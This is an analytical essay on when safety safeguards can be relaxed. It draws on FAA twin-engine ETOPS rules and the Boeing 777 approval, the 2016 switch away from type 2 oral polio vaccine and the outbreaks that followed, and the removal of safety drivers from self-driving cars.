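Shutdowns are useful because they are precursor events, which can lead to a disaster but happen much more often than the disaster itself. Showing directly that double failures are rarer than one in 100 million hours would take about 300 million flight hours without one, by the rule of three. The FAA normally asks for 250,000 engine-hours, enough to produce about 12 shutdowns at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours and five at 0.02.

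If all 250,000 hours fall within the 12-month window and shutdowns occur independently, an aircraft type with a true rate of 0.05 has only about a 1.5% chance of recording 0.02 or less. A type with a true rate of 0.01 would pass about 96% of the time. A pass is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 0.05 relative to 0.01, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.015. The test is less good at catching a type whose rate is just above the limit, since one with a true rate of 0.03 would pass about 24% of the time.

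Evidence also continues to accumulate after approval. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01, an engine shuts down once in about 6,200 eight-hour flights. With 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, that is roughly one shutdown a week, so any deterioration in the engines should show up long before a double failure causes the loss of an aircraft.

The shutdown rate is limited as evidence in two ways. Short flights do not expose equipment to hours of cold at high altitude, so the FAA also required evidence that the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine that can drive a generator, would start after such exposure. The rate also depends on the safeguards in place. Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve. Rates later fell to 0.01 or lower, and the agency gives much of the credit to the stricter design and maintenance requirements that came with ETOPS. The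 low rates are therefore good evidence for longer flights under those requirements, but poor evidence for dropping them.

### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose an aircraft has a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, or 0.00002 per hour. If one engine stops three hours from an airport, the chance that the other fails independently during the diversion is

3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006, or about 1 in 17,000

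A double failure also requires the first engine to stop. There are two engines that could do so, so the chance of a first shutdown in any hour of flight is 2 × 0.00002. Multiplying this by 0.00006 gives 2.4 in a billion, or about one double failure in 420 million flight hours. In general, if r is the shutdown rate per hour and T is the length of the diversion in hours,

chance of losing both engines per flight hour ≈ 2r²T

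The table applies this to three limits, assuming that every diversion takes the maximum time.

| Limit | Required rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails during the diversion | Flight hours per double failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 | 420 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 | 1.25 billion |

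The calculated risk fell at each stage even though the permitted diversions got longer, because risk is proportional to the diversion time and to the square of the shutdown rate. Halving the shutdown rate therefore offsets a fourfold increase in diversion time. The first row matches the 1985 target of one double failure in 100 million hours.

These simplified figures are too pessimistic because most diversions are shorter than the maximum, but the remaining engine may be more likely to fail when it powers the plane alone. The 1985 guidance allowed analysts to adjust the second engine's failure rate for uncertainty in the data. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the 2007 rule, used a model that included the length of the route and the average distance to an airport.

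The working group behind that proposal compared several models and found that at a rate of about 0.01, independent engine failures were no longer a practical reason to limit diversion time. European regulators disagreed slightly and wanted the permitted rate to fall gradually from 0.014 to 0.01 as the limit rose from three hours to ten. The FAA preferred a single standard so it would not have to reassess the engines whenever a manufacturer asked for a longer limit.

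### When both engines fail for the same reason

Squaring the shutdown rate is valid only if the failures are independent. They are not independent in a common-cause failure, where the same problem disables both engines. In 1983, ground staff loaded too little fuel onto a twin-engine airliner, which had to land in North America without power. In 2001, another lost its fuel through a leak the crew had not recognised and glided to an airport in the eastern Atlantic. Both aircraft landed safely, which the FAA called extremely lucky.

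Even a small share of common-cause failures can account for most of the risk of losing both engines. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, this would disable both engines once in 25 million flight hours, about 17 times as often as independent failures during three-hour diversions. If that share stayed the same, halving the shutdown rate would cut the independent risk to a quarter but the common-cause risk only to half.

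The 60-minute limit offered little protection against some of these failures. An aircraft that suddenly loses both engines is in much the same danger an hour from an airport as three hours away. Diversion time still matters for some common causes, such as a fuel leak, where a nearby airport helps if the crew notices the leak early.

Five shutdowns are too few to show whether one shutdown in 1,000 would affect both engines. The FAA therefore calculated the overall shutdown rate but also examined the cause of each significant failure and required corrections. From 1985 it also required an analysis of whether one engine could damage the other if it failed.

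Other rules address fuel and maintenance more directly. Airlines must plan enough fuel to divert if an engine and the cabin pressurisation fail together at the worst point of the route. The 2007 rule added a low-fuel alert that warns the crew while there is still enough fuel to complete a diversion. It also restricts dual maintenance, which is work on the same or similar critical systems during one maintenance visit. This makes it less likely that a mechanic will fit a part wrongly on both engines before the same flight.

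By 2007, other hazards were a bigger concern than independent engine failures. The FAA put the rate of cargo and baggage fires at about one in 10 million flight hours, roughly 40 times the calculated rate of double engine failure in the table's 180-minute row. Fire suppression on an ETOPS flight therefore has to last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

These concerns also exposed a gap in the rules for larger aircraft. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route with normal fuel reserves. If the aircraft lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours into the flight, it would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would not have enough fuel to reach either end of the route. Operators objected that 35 years of experience showed new rules were unnecessary. The FAA still required passenger aircraft with three or four engines to carry enough fuel to reach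 an adequate airport. It did not require the ETOPS maintenance programme for them, because the extra engines provided enough protection. It also exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule because it could not justify the cost.

### Approval that the FAA can withdraw

The FAA approves both the aircraft type and the airline. An airline normally needs 12 months of experience with the same combination of aircraft and engine before it can fly 120-minute routes, and it must show that it can maintain the aircraft and train its crews. Under the 1985 guidance, it also had to make a demonstration flight in which the crew dealt with emergencies such as the loss of an engine, unless the FAA had already seen them do so in a simulation. Because the two approvals are separate, the regulator can act against one badly run airline without restricting others that fly the same aircraft,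 and it can restrict the whole type if the aircraft has a fault.

Airlines have to investigate every shutdown and report their corrective actions. Manufacturers monitor the world fleet. If an airline or an aircraft type no longer meets the standard, the FAA can order repairs, shorten the permitted diversion or withdraw approval.

A reversal trigger is an observation, named in advance, that brings a safeguard back. The FAA explains why a shutdown rate above the limit would work badly as a trigger for small airlines. Ten twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours in a year. One shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01, for 12 months. A fleet of 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns in a year and remain below the limit.

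If the small fleet's true rate were 0.005, half the limit, the fleet would still have at least one shutdown in about 31% of years. Automatically withdrawing approval would often punish a good airline for bad luck. The FAA therefore says it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate, but it may if it finds a systemic problem or a cause common to several shutdowns.

The Air Line Pilots Association, another pilots' union, asked what rate would lead the FAA to act. The agency set rates, slightly higher than those for the world fleet, at which an airline must review its whole operation, but it used its own judgement to decide when to withdraw approval. This discretion avoids many false alarms but also lets a regulator delay when withdrawing approval would be expensive or embarrassing.

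The union had been wary of ETOPS in the 1980s. Reich (2003), a United Airlines captain who led its ETOPS team, wrote in its magazine that 18 years of experience had shown the flights to be safe and reliable. By 2004 airlines were operating more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and the engine shutdown rate had roughly halved.

### The Boeing 777: tests in place of service

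Boeing wanted the 777 to cross oceans without first spending years on shorter routes. It asked the FAA to approve the aircraft for 180 minutes as soon as it entered service, before it had any shutdown record. In *Special Conditions* (1994), the agency set out what Boeing would have to do instead of building that record and answered its critics.

Two of the seven commenters opposed 180-minute approval without service experience. One of them suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for engines based on existing technology, or 50,000 for new technology. A third commenter said that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had ever been reliable enough from its first day in service, and argued that the required shutdown rates were too low for a test programme to demonstrate statistically.

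The FAA agreed with the statistical point. Boeing had to complete 1,000 test flights that simulated airline service. If these flights averaged three hours (an illustrative figure), they would produce 6,000 engine-hours. With no shutdowns, the 95% upper bound on the shutdown rate would be 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, or 25 times the limit for 180 minutes. A type with five times the permitted rate would complete the flights without a shutdown about 55% of the time.

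But the FAA did not rely on those flights to measure the rate. It argued that most early failures came from basic flaws in design or manufacturing, which testing could find if it was thorough enough. Boeing had to design the engines and their supporting systems to prevent shutdowns, and to show that it had corrected the causes of shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft. It had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, then take it apart to look for damage. It also had to fly that engine, or another well-used one, for part of the 1,000-flight test. Any problem that threatened ETOPS safety needed a proven fix before approval, and a problem that required a major redesign could delay approval or shorten the permitted diversion.

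The FAA supported the 3,000-cycle test by saying that 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft appeared within 3,000 flights. This evidence is useful, but it describes whole fleets. A flaw that stops one engine in 50 during its first 3,000 flights would have only a 2% chance of stopping a single test engine. Taking the engine apart improves the chance of finding the flaw, because inspectors may see wear or cracks before they cause a shutdown.

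The agency also pointed to the Airbus A320. Four months after it entered service, its shutdown rate with one type of engine was 0.14, and the rate took 16 months to fall to 0.02. There had been only two shutdowns in two years, and the early rate was high because the fleet had flown so few hours. The FAA concluded that the aircraft had been reliable from the start. That may well be true, but as the critics had argued, the agency needed the service record to find out.

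The critics' compromise would probably have been a fairly small burden. At the flying rate in the FAA's small-fleet example, ten aircraft would accumulate 50,000 engine-hours in about eight months, and they could have carried passengers on 120-minute routes in the meantime. The evidence would still have been limited, because even 50,000 hours without a shutdown would give an upper bound on the shutdown rate of 0.06, three times the limit. But airlines would have flown and maintained the aircraft in regular service before the longest flights began.

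The 777 entered service in June 1995 with 180-minute approval. Boeing (2011) reported that the aircraft had since made more than 2 million ETOPS flights, and that 53 airlines were flying over 22,000 a month. The FAA considered the method successful enough to include it in the 2007 rule as a permanent alternative to service experience. The 777's record supports the decision to approve it, but a single case cannot show how reliably the method would have identified an aircraft that should not be approved.

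The same argument came up again in 2014, when the FAA approved the Boeing 787 for 330 minutes. According to AVweb's *FlyersRights*, the passenger group FlyersRights objected that the aircraft had not completed the traditional two years of trouble-free operation. Regulators had previously grounded the 787 worldwide, and the approval came a week after US accident investigators warned about how its batteries had been certified.

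## The 2016 withdrawal of type 2 oral polio vaccine

Polio is a viral disease that can cause permanent paralysis, and the virus has three types. The oral vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. It has helped cut polio cases by more than 99% since 1988, but in rare cases the weakened virus causes polio. In April 2016, 155 countries and territories stopped using the type 2 part of the vaccine within the same two weeks. Over the next eight years, outbreaks of type 2 polio paralysed more than 3,300 children.

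The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and UNICEF, coordinated the withdrawal, usually called "the switch". Countries replaced a vaccine against all three types of poliovirus with one against types 1 and 3. GPEI relaxed its safeguard almost everywhere at once, whereas the FAA could relax its limit for one airline at a time and tighten it again if engines became less reliable. The only quick way to restore GPEI's safeguard was to use a live vaccine that could start new outbreaks.

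### Why GPEI wanted to withdraw the vaccine

Laboratories last detected wild type 2 virus in 1999, and a global commission declared it eradicated in September 2015. By then the vaccine was the only known cause of type 2 polio. The weakened virus in the vaccine paralyses a few children directly. Where few people are immune, it can also pass from child to child for months, mutating until it spreads and paralyses like wild virus, which is called a vaccine-derived outbreak.

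The SAGE Polio Working Group (2015), which advises WHO's main immunisation committee, estimated that the type 2 component, though a safeguard, directly paralysed 100–200 children a year, or 1,600–3,200 between 2000 and 2015. Known outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus had paralysed another 684. Type 2 accounted for over 97% of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine and Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015).

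But the type 2 component also protected children against the outbreaks it caused. It produces immunity in the gut, which makes it harder for the virus to spread. GPEI replaced this protection with an injected vaccine made from killed virus, which prevents paralysis but does much less to stop transmission. Israel, for example, had high coverage with the injected vaccine and had not used the oral one since 2004, yet wild type 1 virus circulated there unnoticed.

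Children born after the switch would have little gut immunity to type 2, and their number would grow every year. GPEI had to eliminate any remaining type 2 virus before it reached them.

### The trigger and the default date

GPEI's plan required at least six months with no persistent vaccine-derived outbreak of type 2 to trigger withdrawal. An outbreak counted as persistent if the virus was still circulating more than six months after it was first detected. The plan also set five readiness criteria. Countries had to introduce at least one dose of the injected vaccine and license the new oral vaccine for routine use. GPEI needed surveillance and a response plan for type 2 outbreaks, including a vaccine stockpile. Laboratories had to list and secure their type 2 virus, and the global commission had to confirm that wild type 2 virus was gone.

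In April 2015, WHO's main committee on immunisation, the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE), told countries to plan firmly for withdrawal in April 2016, and said it would consider a delay only if the risk of continued type 2 transmission looked high in October 2015. This made withdrawal the default and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a delay, the reverse of Feng and colleagues' procedure. Withdrawal could go ahead even if the risk was moderate or unknown. A firm date had practical advantages, because regulators in dozens of countries had to approve a vaccine, manufacturers had to change what they produced, and the Working Group feared that countries would take a second date less seriously if the first one slipped.

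*Virologic Monitoring of Poliovirus Type 2* (Diop, Asghar and colleagues, 2017) lists type 2 outbreaks in five countries in 2015 (Nigeria, Pakistan, Guinea, Myanmar and South Sudan) and isolated detections of vaccine-derived virus in 22. Nigeria and Pakistan had both had persistent strains, last detected in Pakistan in March and in Nigeria in May, about four months before the Working Group met in September. On a literal reading, the trigger had not been met, but the group concluded that transmission of both strains had "probably been stopped", rated the remaining risk as low, and unanimously recommended going ahead with the withdrawal.

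Guinea showed that a period without reported cases is weak evidence that the virus is gone. Ebola had disrupted the country's surveillance, and an outbreak confirmed in September 2015 was linked to a case from August 2014, so the virus had apparently spread unnoticed for about a year. Type 2 virus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects. By the rule of three, an area with no paralysed children could still have had up to about 6,000 infections, even if doctors there would have recognised every case of paralysis. Sewage tests can find the virus sooner, but in mid-2015 only about two dozen countries were known to use them.

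The definition of "persistent" made this problem worse. The six-month period began when the virus was detected, so an undetected outbreak could not count as persistent. Poor surveillance therefore made the trigger easier to meet.

The Working Group also argued that GPEI could stop outbreaks quickly. Outside Nigeria and Pakistan, countries had stopped 11 of the 12 type 2 outbreaks since 2010 in under six months. Including two outbreaks in Nigeria and Pakistan that became persistent makes the count 11 of 14. More importantly, the safeguard confounded the record, because countries had stopped those outbreaks while routine vaccination was still giving children gut immunity to type 2, which it would no longer do after the switch.

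Planners expected three outbreaks in the first year after withdrawal. Even with the better figure, an 11 in 12 chance of stopping each outbreak quickly, the chance of stopping all three quickly was only about 77%, assuming the outbreaks were independent.

### Which conditions GPEI met

In September 2015, the Working Group acknowledged that GPEI had not fully met the readiness criteria, but it saw no critical gaps. Molodecky and Sutter (2024) were much more critical in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*. GPEI had commissioned the two polio experts to find out what went wrong, and an annex to their evaluation compares the main conditions with what happened.

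| Condition | What happened | Verdict in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No persistent type 2 outbreak | Nigeria reported vaccine-derived virus in Borno state on 28 April 2016 | Not met in the annex, "largely met" in the main text |
| Confirmation that wild type 2 is gone | The global commission confirmed it in September 2015 | Met |
| Enough licensed oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 | No shortages | Met |
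| One dose of injected vaccine in routine use | 20 countries started late and 29 ran out | Not met |
| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | 519 million doses, against an initial plan for 750 million | Not met |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Too little vaccine for the number of campaigns in the original protocol | Not met |
| Surveillance able to find outbreaks | Seven outbreaks were spreading undetected at the time of the switch | Not met |
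| Collection and destruction of the old vaccine | Several countries still had stocks after three months | Not met |
| Withdrawal everywhere within two weeks | A few countries, including Egypt, waited until May | Met |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The stockpile fell short of the initial plan, but planners had lowered the target before the switch. Molodecky and Sutter proposed standards where the original plan had none and asked a board of polio experts to review them, so some of the standards GPEI failed did not exist in 2015.

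The shortage of injected vaccine is harder to excuse because GPEI knew about it in advance. It had secured only 233 million doses by the time of the switch and was 208 million short. The Working Group had expected only Indonesia and ten other countries to start late, but 49 countries ended up without the vaccine.

It was also unclear what would stop the switch. According to Molodecky and Sutter, a persistent outbreak detected between March and September 2015 was supposed to postpone it until at least April 2017. The strain that Nigeria found in May 2015 seems to fit that description, but the date did not change. The plan had no instructions for anything detected between October and April. According to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025), Nigeria collected the Borno sewage sample in March 2016, but the results came back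 only in late April, when countries were already switching.

### Early success and delayed harm

The first results looked good. In early 2016, before the switch, 46 countries were detecting type 2 virus, including the vaccine virus. A year later the number was seven, and Diop and colleagues wrote that GPEI had "successfully accomplished" the withdrawal. In *Study shows "the switch" was a success*, Sutter described similar findings from stool and sewage samples collected in 112 countries over the first 15 months after the switch. Sutter was then a WHO official and later co-wrote the 2024 evaluation.

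These studies measured whether the vaccine virus was disappearing, and in most places it was. They could not show whether GPEI could contain outbreaks after several years of newborns had gone without the vaccine, because those years had not yet passed. But there were early warnings. By March 2017, six countries had held 19 vaccination campaigns with the type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks, and Sutter acknowledged that outbreaks in Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and the Horn of Africa were proving very hard to stop.

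In the first two years after the withdrawal, only four countries had type 2 outbreaks. There were 84 cases in the third year, 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth, when the virus paralysed children in 24 countries. By April 2024 the total had passed 3,300 cases in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion on outbreak response.

Molodecky and Sutter compare this with 318 cases in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016, and call it a tenfold increase. Because the two periods differ in length, the annual average rose closer to eightfold, from about 50 cases to just over 400.

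The evaluators softened their wording before publication but kept the main numbers. Their April 2024 draft, *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, called the switch "an unqualified failure" and referred to the "inability or unwillingness" of GPEI's leaders to recognise the problem. The September version called it "a failure" and mentioned only inability.

An earlier version of the annex, GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*, also labelled three unmet conditions as key to the overall failure: response capacity, the injected vaccine and the destruction of old stocks. The final version has no such labels. The label was probably too strong for the old stocks, at least, since the evaluation links them to only one likely outbreak, which began in Pakistan in 2019.

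### Whether the switch prevented more paralysis than it caused

The switch also spared the children whom the vaccine would have directly paralysed, which at 100–200 cases a year would have been 800–1,600 children over eight years. If outbreaks had continued at their earlier rate of about 50 cases a year, they would have added roughly 400 cases. On these figures, keeping the vaccine would have led to about 1,200–2,000 cases, 1,300–2,100 fewer than the 3,300 that followed its withdrawal.

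This estimate is rough, because nobody counted the children who escaped paralysis. The 100–200 range is itself an estimate, although GPEI's *OPV Cessation* gives a similar figure of about 200 a year. The calculation also overstates the direct harm that the switch avoided, for two reasons. Countries later gave children hundreds of millions of doses of live type 2 vaccine to control outbreaks. And without the switch, the new injected vaccine would have prevented some of the paralysis caused by the oral vaccine.

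The main point in the switch's favour is that vaccine-derived outbreaks might have become more common anyway, because GPEI was cutting back preventive vaccination campaigns. For the switch to have prevented as much paralysis as it caused by 2024, outbreaks under continued use of the type 2 vaccine would have had to paralyse about 210–310 children a year, four to six times the earlier average. That is possible, but none of the evidence from before the switch points to an increase that large.

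The balance could still change in the long run, because the vaccine's direct harm would have continued for as long as countries used it. The switch prevents more paralysis than it causes in any year with fewer than about 150–250 outbreak cases. Wassilak and colleagues put the 2020 peak at 1,082 cases. GPEI says cases fell by about 60% between 2020 and 2023, which leaves more than 400 in 2023, still above that range.

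### Whether the decision was premature

Molodecky and Sutter mainly blame GPEI's failure to stop outbreaks and leaders who did not react to the growing problem. They treat undetected transmission and gaps in immunity as contributing factors. If they are right, the decision to withdraw the vaccine may have been reasonable, but its execution was at fault.

There is good evidence for this view. Vaccine used before the switch seeded about as many outbreaks as the planners had predicted. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their outbreaks with large campaigns that included the injected vaccine, while Nigeria and the DRC did not, and the virus spread to their neighbours. In the fourth year after the switch, 42% of type 2 detections came from areas that recent campaigns in the same country had left out. Another 26% came from places that had just had at least two campaigns, which suggests that vaccinators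 had missed many children. For 44% of detections, the next local campaign came more than three months after GPEI's headquarters learned of the virus.

The evaluators were not entirely detached from the policy. The evaluation discloses that Sutter had been responsible for withdrawal policy at WHO and that Molodecky had worked on the immunity estimates that informed the decision. Blaming the response makes the original policy look better than blaming the decision would. But the evaluators also called the switch a failure and listed many unmet conditions, so they were hardly protecting the policy.

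A bigger difficulty is that the ability to respond to outbreaks was one of the conditions for withdrawal. Campaigns were too small partly because vaccine was in short supply, and GPEI knew in 2015 that it would not have enough injected vaccine. Researchers also identified gaps in immunity that year, but the plan never specified how much immunity each area needed.

The deadline itself probably did some damage. The DRC went nearly a year without a type 2 campaign, then held two national ones in March and April 2016, just before the switch. Molodecky and Sutter blame the rush to meet the requirements for leaving too many children without immunity and for seeding outbreaks that were detected about a year later. The DRC has since had more than 700 cases.

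By the estimates above, a year's delay would have led to 150–250 additional cases, while the failure led to about 3,300. Even a small reduction in the chance of failure, anything more than about 5–8 percentage points, would therefore have justified waiting, though officials in 2015 could not have known how bad a failure would be.

It is less clear that a one-year delay would have brought that improvement. Somalia's outbreak was not detected until October 2017 and the one in the Philippines until June 2019, so both would still have been undetected in April 2017. Ghana and Angola did not introduce the injected vaccine until January 2018. The Working Group also reasonably argued that GPEI's capacity in Africa was at its peak and would soon shrink.

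The decision looks premature, because GPEI had not shown that it could control outbreaks under the conditions the switch would create. But postponing the switch to April 2017 without changing anything else might well have had the same outcome. There was a stronger case for waiting until the missing vaccine was available, however long that took.

### Why the vaccine was hard to bring back

GPEI kept a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine for outbreaks but could not easily replace the doses it used. To keep the virus from escaping after the switch, the plan imposed strict rules on handling it, and manufacturers stopped producing the bulk vaccine. The planners had sized the stockpile assuming that outbreaks would become rarer each year.

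When outbreaks grew, GPEI rationed the vaccine. The original guidelines called for at least five campaigns per outbreak, each covering two million people or more. By mid-2017 GPEI had cut both numbers in half and removed the injected vaccine from outbreak response. Countries used about 110 million doses of type 2 oral vaccine in the third year after the switch and about the same in the fourth, even though cases rose more than sixfold. By the time supply improved in the fifth year, the virus was widespread.

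Using the stockpile also carried the risk that had justified the withdrawal. A campaign that immunises enough children stops both the outbreak virus and the vaccine virus, but one that reaches too few releases live vaccine virus among many susceptible children, and some of it may evolve into a new outbreak that needs another campaign. According to Wassilak and colleagues, campaigns with the original type 2 vaccine had produced 51 new outbreak strains by March 2025. The risk grew over time because each year there were more children without immunity around the edges of every campaign.

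In the DRC, 22 of the 26 outbreak strains found since the switch came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country. The country stopped about 70% of the strains, but new ones kept appearing. Pakistan and Afghanistan eventually stopped theirs, so the cycle could be broken. But even with the large vaccination operations they had kept up to fight wild polio, it took them two years, and they had more than 500 cases.

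Developers produced a more genetically stable type 2 vaccine, which countries began to use in March 2021. It seems safer, but it had still seeded 19 new strains by March 2025. Before it was available, many countries put off their vaccination campaigns to wait for it, partly because officials had warned them about the risks of the old vaccine, and the delay helped the outbreaks spread.

The injected vaccine was the only fallback that could not start an outbreak. The evaluation cites modelling that suggests even its incomplete rollout protected more than 50,000 children. A WHO committee recommended stretching supplies by injecting smaller doses into the skin, but few countries did so. The technique is awkward, the devices that make it easier are expensive, and regulators had not approved the vaccine for that use.

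### Planning the next withdrawal

GPEI intends to withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine once wild polio is gone. The stakes will be higher, because type 1 virus paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to eliminate every persistent vaccine-derived outbreak first, including type 2, and to show it can close new ones within six months of their becoming persistent. They also want it to keep buying outbreak vaccine for more than five years after the withdrawal, and to restart that period after each outbreak.

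One proposal is to withdraw the vaccine region by region rather than everywhere at once. Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific would go first, then South-East Asia, and finally the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. GPEI had chosen a single date in 2016 because a country that kept using the vaccine after its neighbours had stopped could export vaccine-derived virus to those neighbours, whose children would be increasingly susceptible to it. But the single date meant that no country could learn from another's withdrawal before its own.

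Exported virus is much less dangerous when the countries that stop first have high coverage with the injected vaccine. In Egypt, where routine vaccination reaches over 95% of children, type 2 virus circulated for about two years from 2020 without paralysing anyone. Phasing would therefore limit the damage from a mistake. But the final stage would still be largely untested, because success in Europe would be weak evidence of what would happen in northern Nigeria, much as Sri Lanka's unsprayed wet zone was a poor guide to its dry zone.

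The evaluators also found that GPEI had no alternative plan in 2016 and no definition of failure. The programme's leadership had changed in December 2014 and again in early 2016, so the people in charge after the switch inherited a plan that did not specify when to change course. For any future withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter want critics of the plan to draw up a "plan B". GPEI should define success and failure beforehand, decide what it will do if the withdrawal fails, review progress every three months, and make a final judgement at the end of the second year.

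That last deadline may be too early. Two years after the 2016 switch, only four countries had reported outbreaks, and a review based on case counts could have concluded that the switch had succeeded just before cases rose sharply. But if GPEI had counted any outbreak lasting more than six months as a failure, the outbreaks in Nigeria and the DRC would have triggered a warning in time. The definition of failure probably matters more than the frequency of reviews. Such a definition can serve as a trigger for reversing the switch only if enough vaccine remains to do so.

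### GPEI's response and the position since

GPEI accepted that it had fallen short on measures to limit the risk before and after the switch. It defended the decision itself as based on the best evidence available at the time, and said immunity in some places had turned out lower than estimated. That fairly describes part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why GPEI went ahead without the injected vaccine that its own criteria required. GPEI says it has used the lessons to draw up new triggers and sort countries by risk for the next withdrawal, and that SAGE has endorsed this approach.

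As of March 2025, countries had reported 3,664 cases from type 2 outbreaks for the years 2017 to 2024. Supply of the newer vaccine is no longer a major problem, according to Wassilak and colleagues, but campaigns still start late and miss too many children. In late 2024, five western European countries found type 2 virus of Nigerian origin in their sewage, and three were still finding it in 2025.

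Donor governments cut GPEI's funding in early 2025, and the programme has since lost field staff in every country it supports. Wassilak and colleagues warned in October 2025 that the cuts could reverse all its progress. Even before the cuts, Molodecky and Sutter had estimated that GPEI would need at least five years of maximum effort before it could safely withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine, which means 2029 at the earliest.

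## Removing safety drivers from self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually begin with a person on board who can intervene. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, while a safety monitor may sit in the passenger seat with some way to stop the car. Either is expensive, because a taxi company saves little by automating the driving if it still pays someone to ride in every car.

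Companies can remove safety drivers far more gradually than GPEI could withdraw its vaccine. They can take the drivers out of ten cars in one district and put them back the next day. But when companies first decide to remove drivers, nearly all their evidence comes from cars that had one on board. Sri Lanka's malaria count had the same flaw, because it was also measured while the safeguard was in place.

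### What a safety driver hides

The crash rate with a safety driver on board depends on both the software and the driver. A low rate might mean that the software drives well, or that it drives badly and alert safety drivers keep correcting it. Safety drivers can also raise the rate, for example by swerving into something when the software was handling the situation safely.

To estimate the rate without a driver, developers examine what would have happened after each takeover. The car records what its sensors detect. Engineers replay the recording in a simulator but leave the software in control, and they use a model to predict how other road users would have reacted. If the simulated car hits something, they count a simulated crash. The estimate is then

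crashes without a driver ≈ actual crashes + simulated crashes

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020) reports such a count from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. In about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver, Waymo counted 18 actual collisions or contacts and 29 simulated ones. That is one per 340,000 miles for the actual contacts alone, and one per 130,000 with the simulated ones included. If the simulations missed a third of the contacts that drivers had prevented, the true rate would be about one per 100,000 miles.

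These simulations can underestimate or overestimate the number of crashes. If the model makes an oncoming driver brake promptly, the simulation misses a crash that a distracted driver would have caused. If it makes pedestrians too passive, it produces crashes that would not have happened. The replay also depends on what the sensors recorded, so an object that the car never detected may be missing from the simulation. Engineers can replay only the takeovers that happened, and takeovers become rarer both when the software improves and when safety drivers stop paying attention.

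A developer can check its method after removing the first few drivers, by comparing the crash rate it predicted with the rate it gets.

### Too few miles to count deaths

How far would a self-driving car have to travel to show that it is no deadlier than a human driver? Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

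3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. The table gives their results for deaths and for more common events.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
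| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

After 11 billion miles, the distance in the last row, a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of proving that its death rate is lower. After 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on two assumptions behind the 275-million-mile figure. The first is that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. In practice, developers keep updating the software, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The second is that mileage is the only evidence. Developers also have simulations, track tests and analyses of past failures, much as the FAA relied on design reviews and ground tests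 for the Boeing 777. This evidence can reduce the miles needed, but there is no agreed way to calculate by how much.

Developers and regulators therefore mostly count crashes and injuries. Reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths, so they can serve as precursor events, as engine shutdowns do in aviation. They are less closely linked to the disaster, though, because most minor car crashes have little in common with fatal ones, whereas losing both engines consists of two shutdowns. For example, other drivers could often rear-end a self-driving car at traffic lights whether it is good or bad at detecting pedestrians.

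### Uber: from two operators to one

Uber tested modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, with two people in each car. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and the other logged events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives two reasons in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A new tablet had made logging simpler, and using one operator per car let Uber run more cars. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

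The cars also drove without Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. However, Uber's software did not fully replace Volvo's system. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, leaving the rest to the operator.

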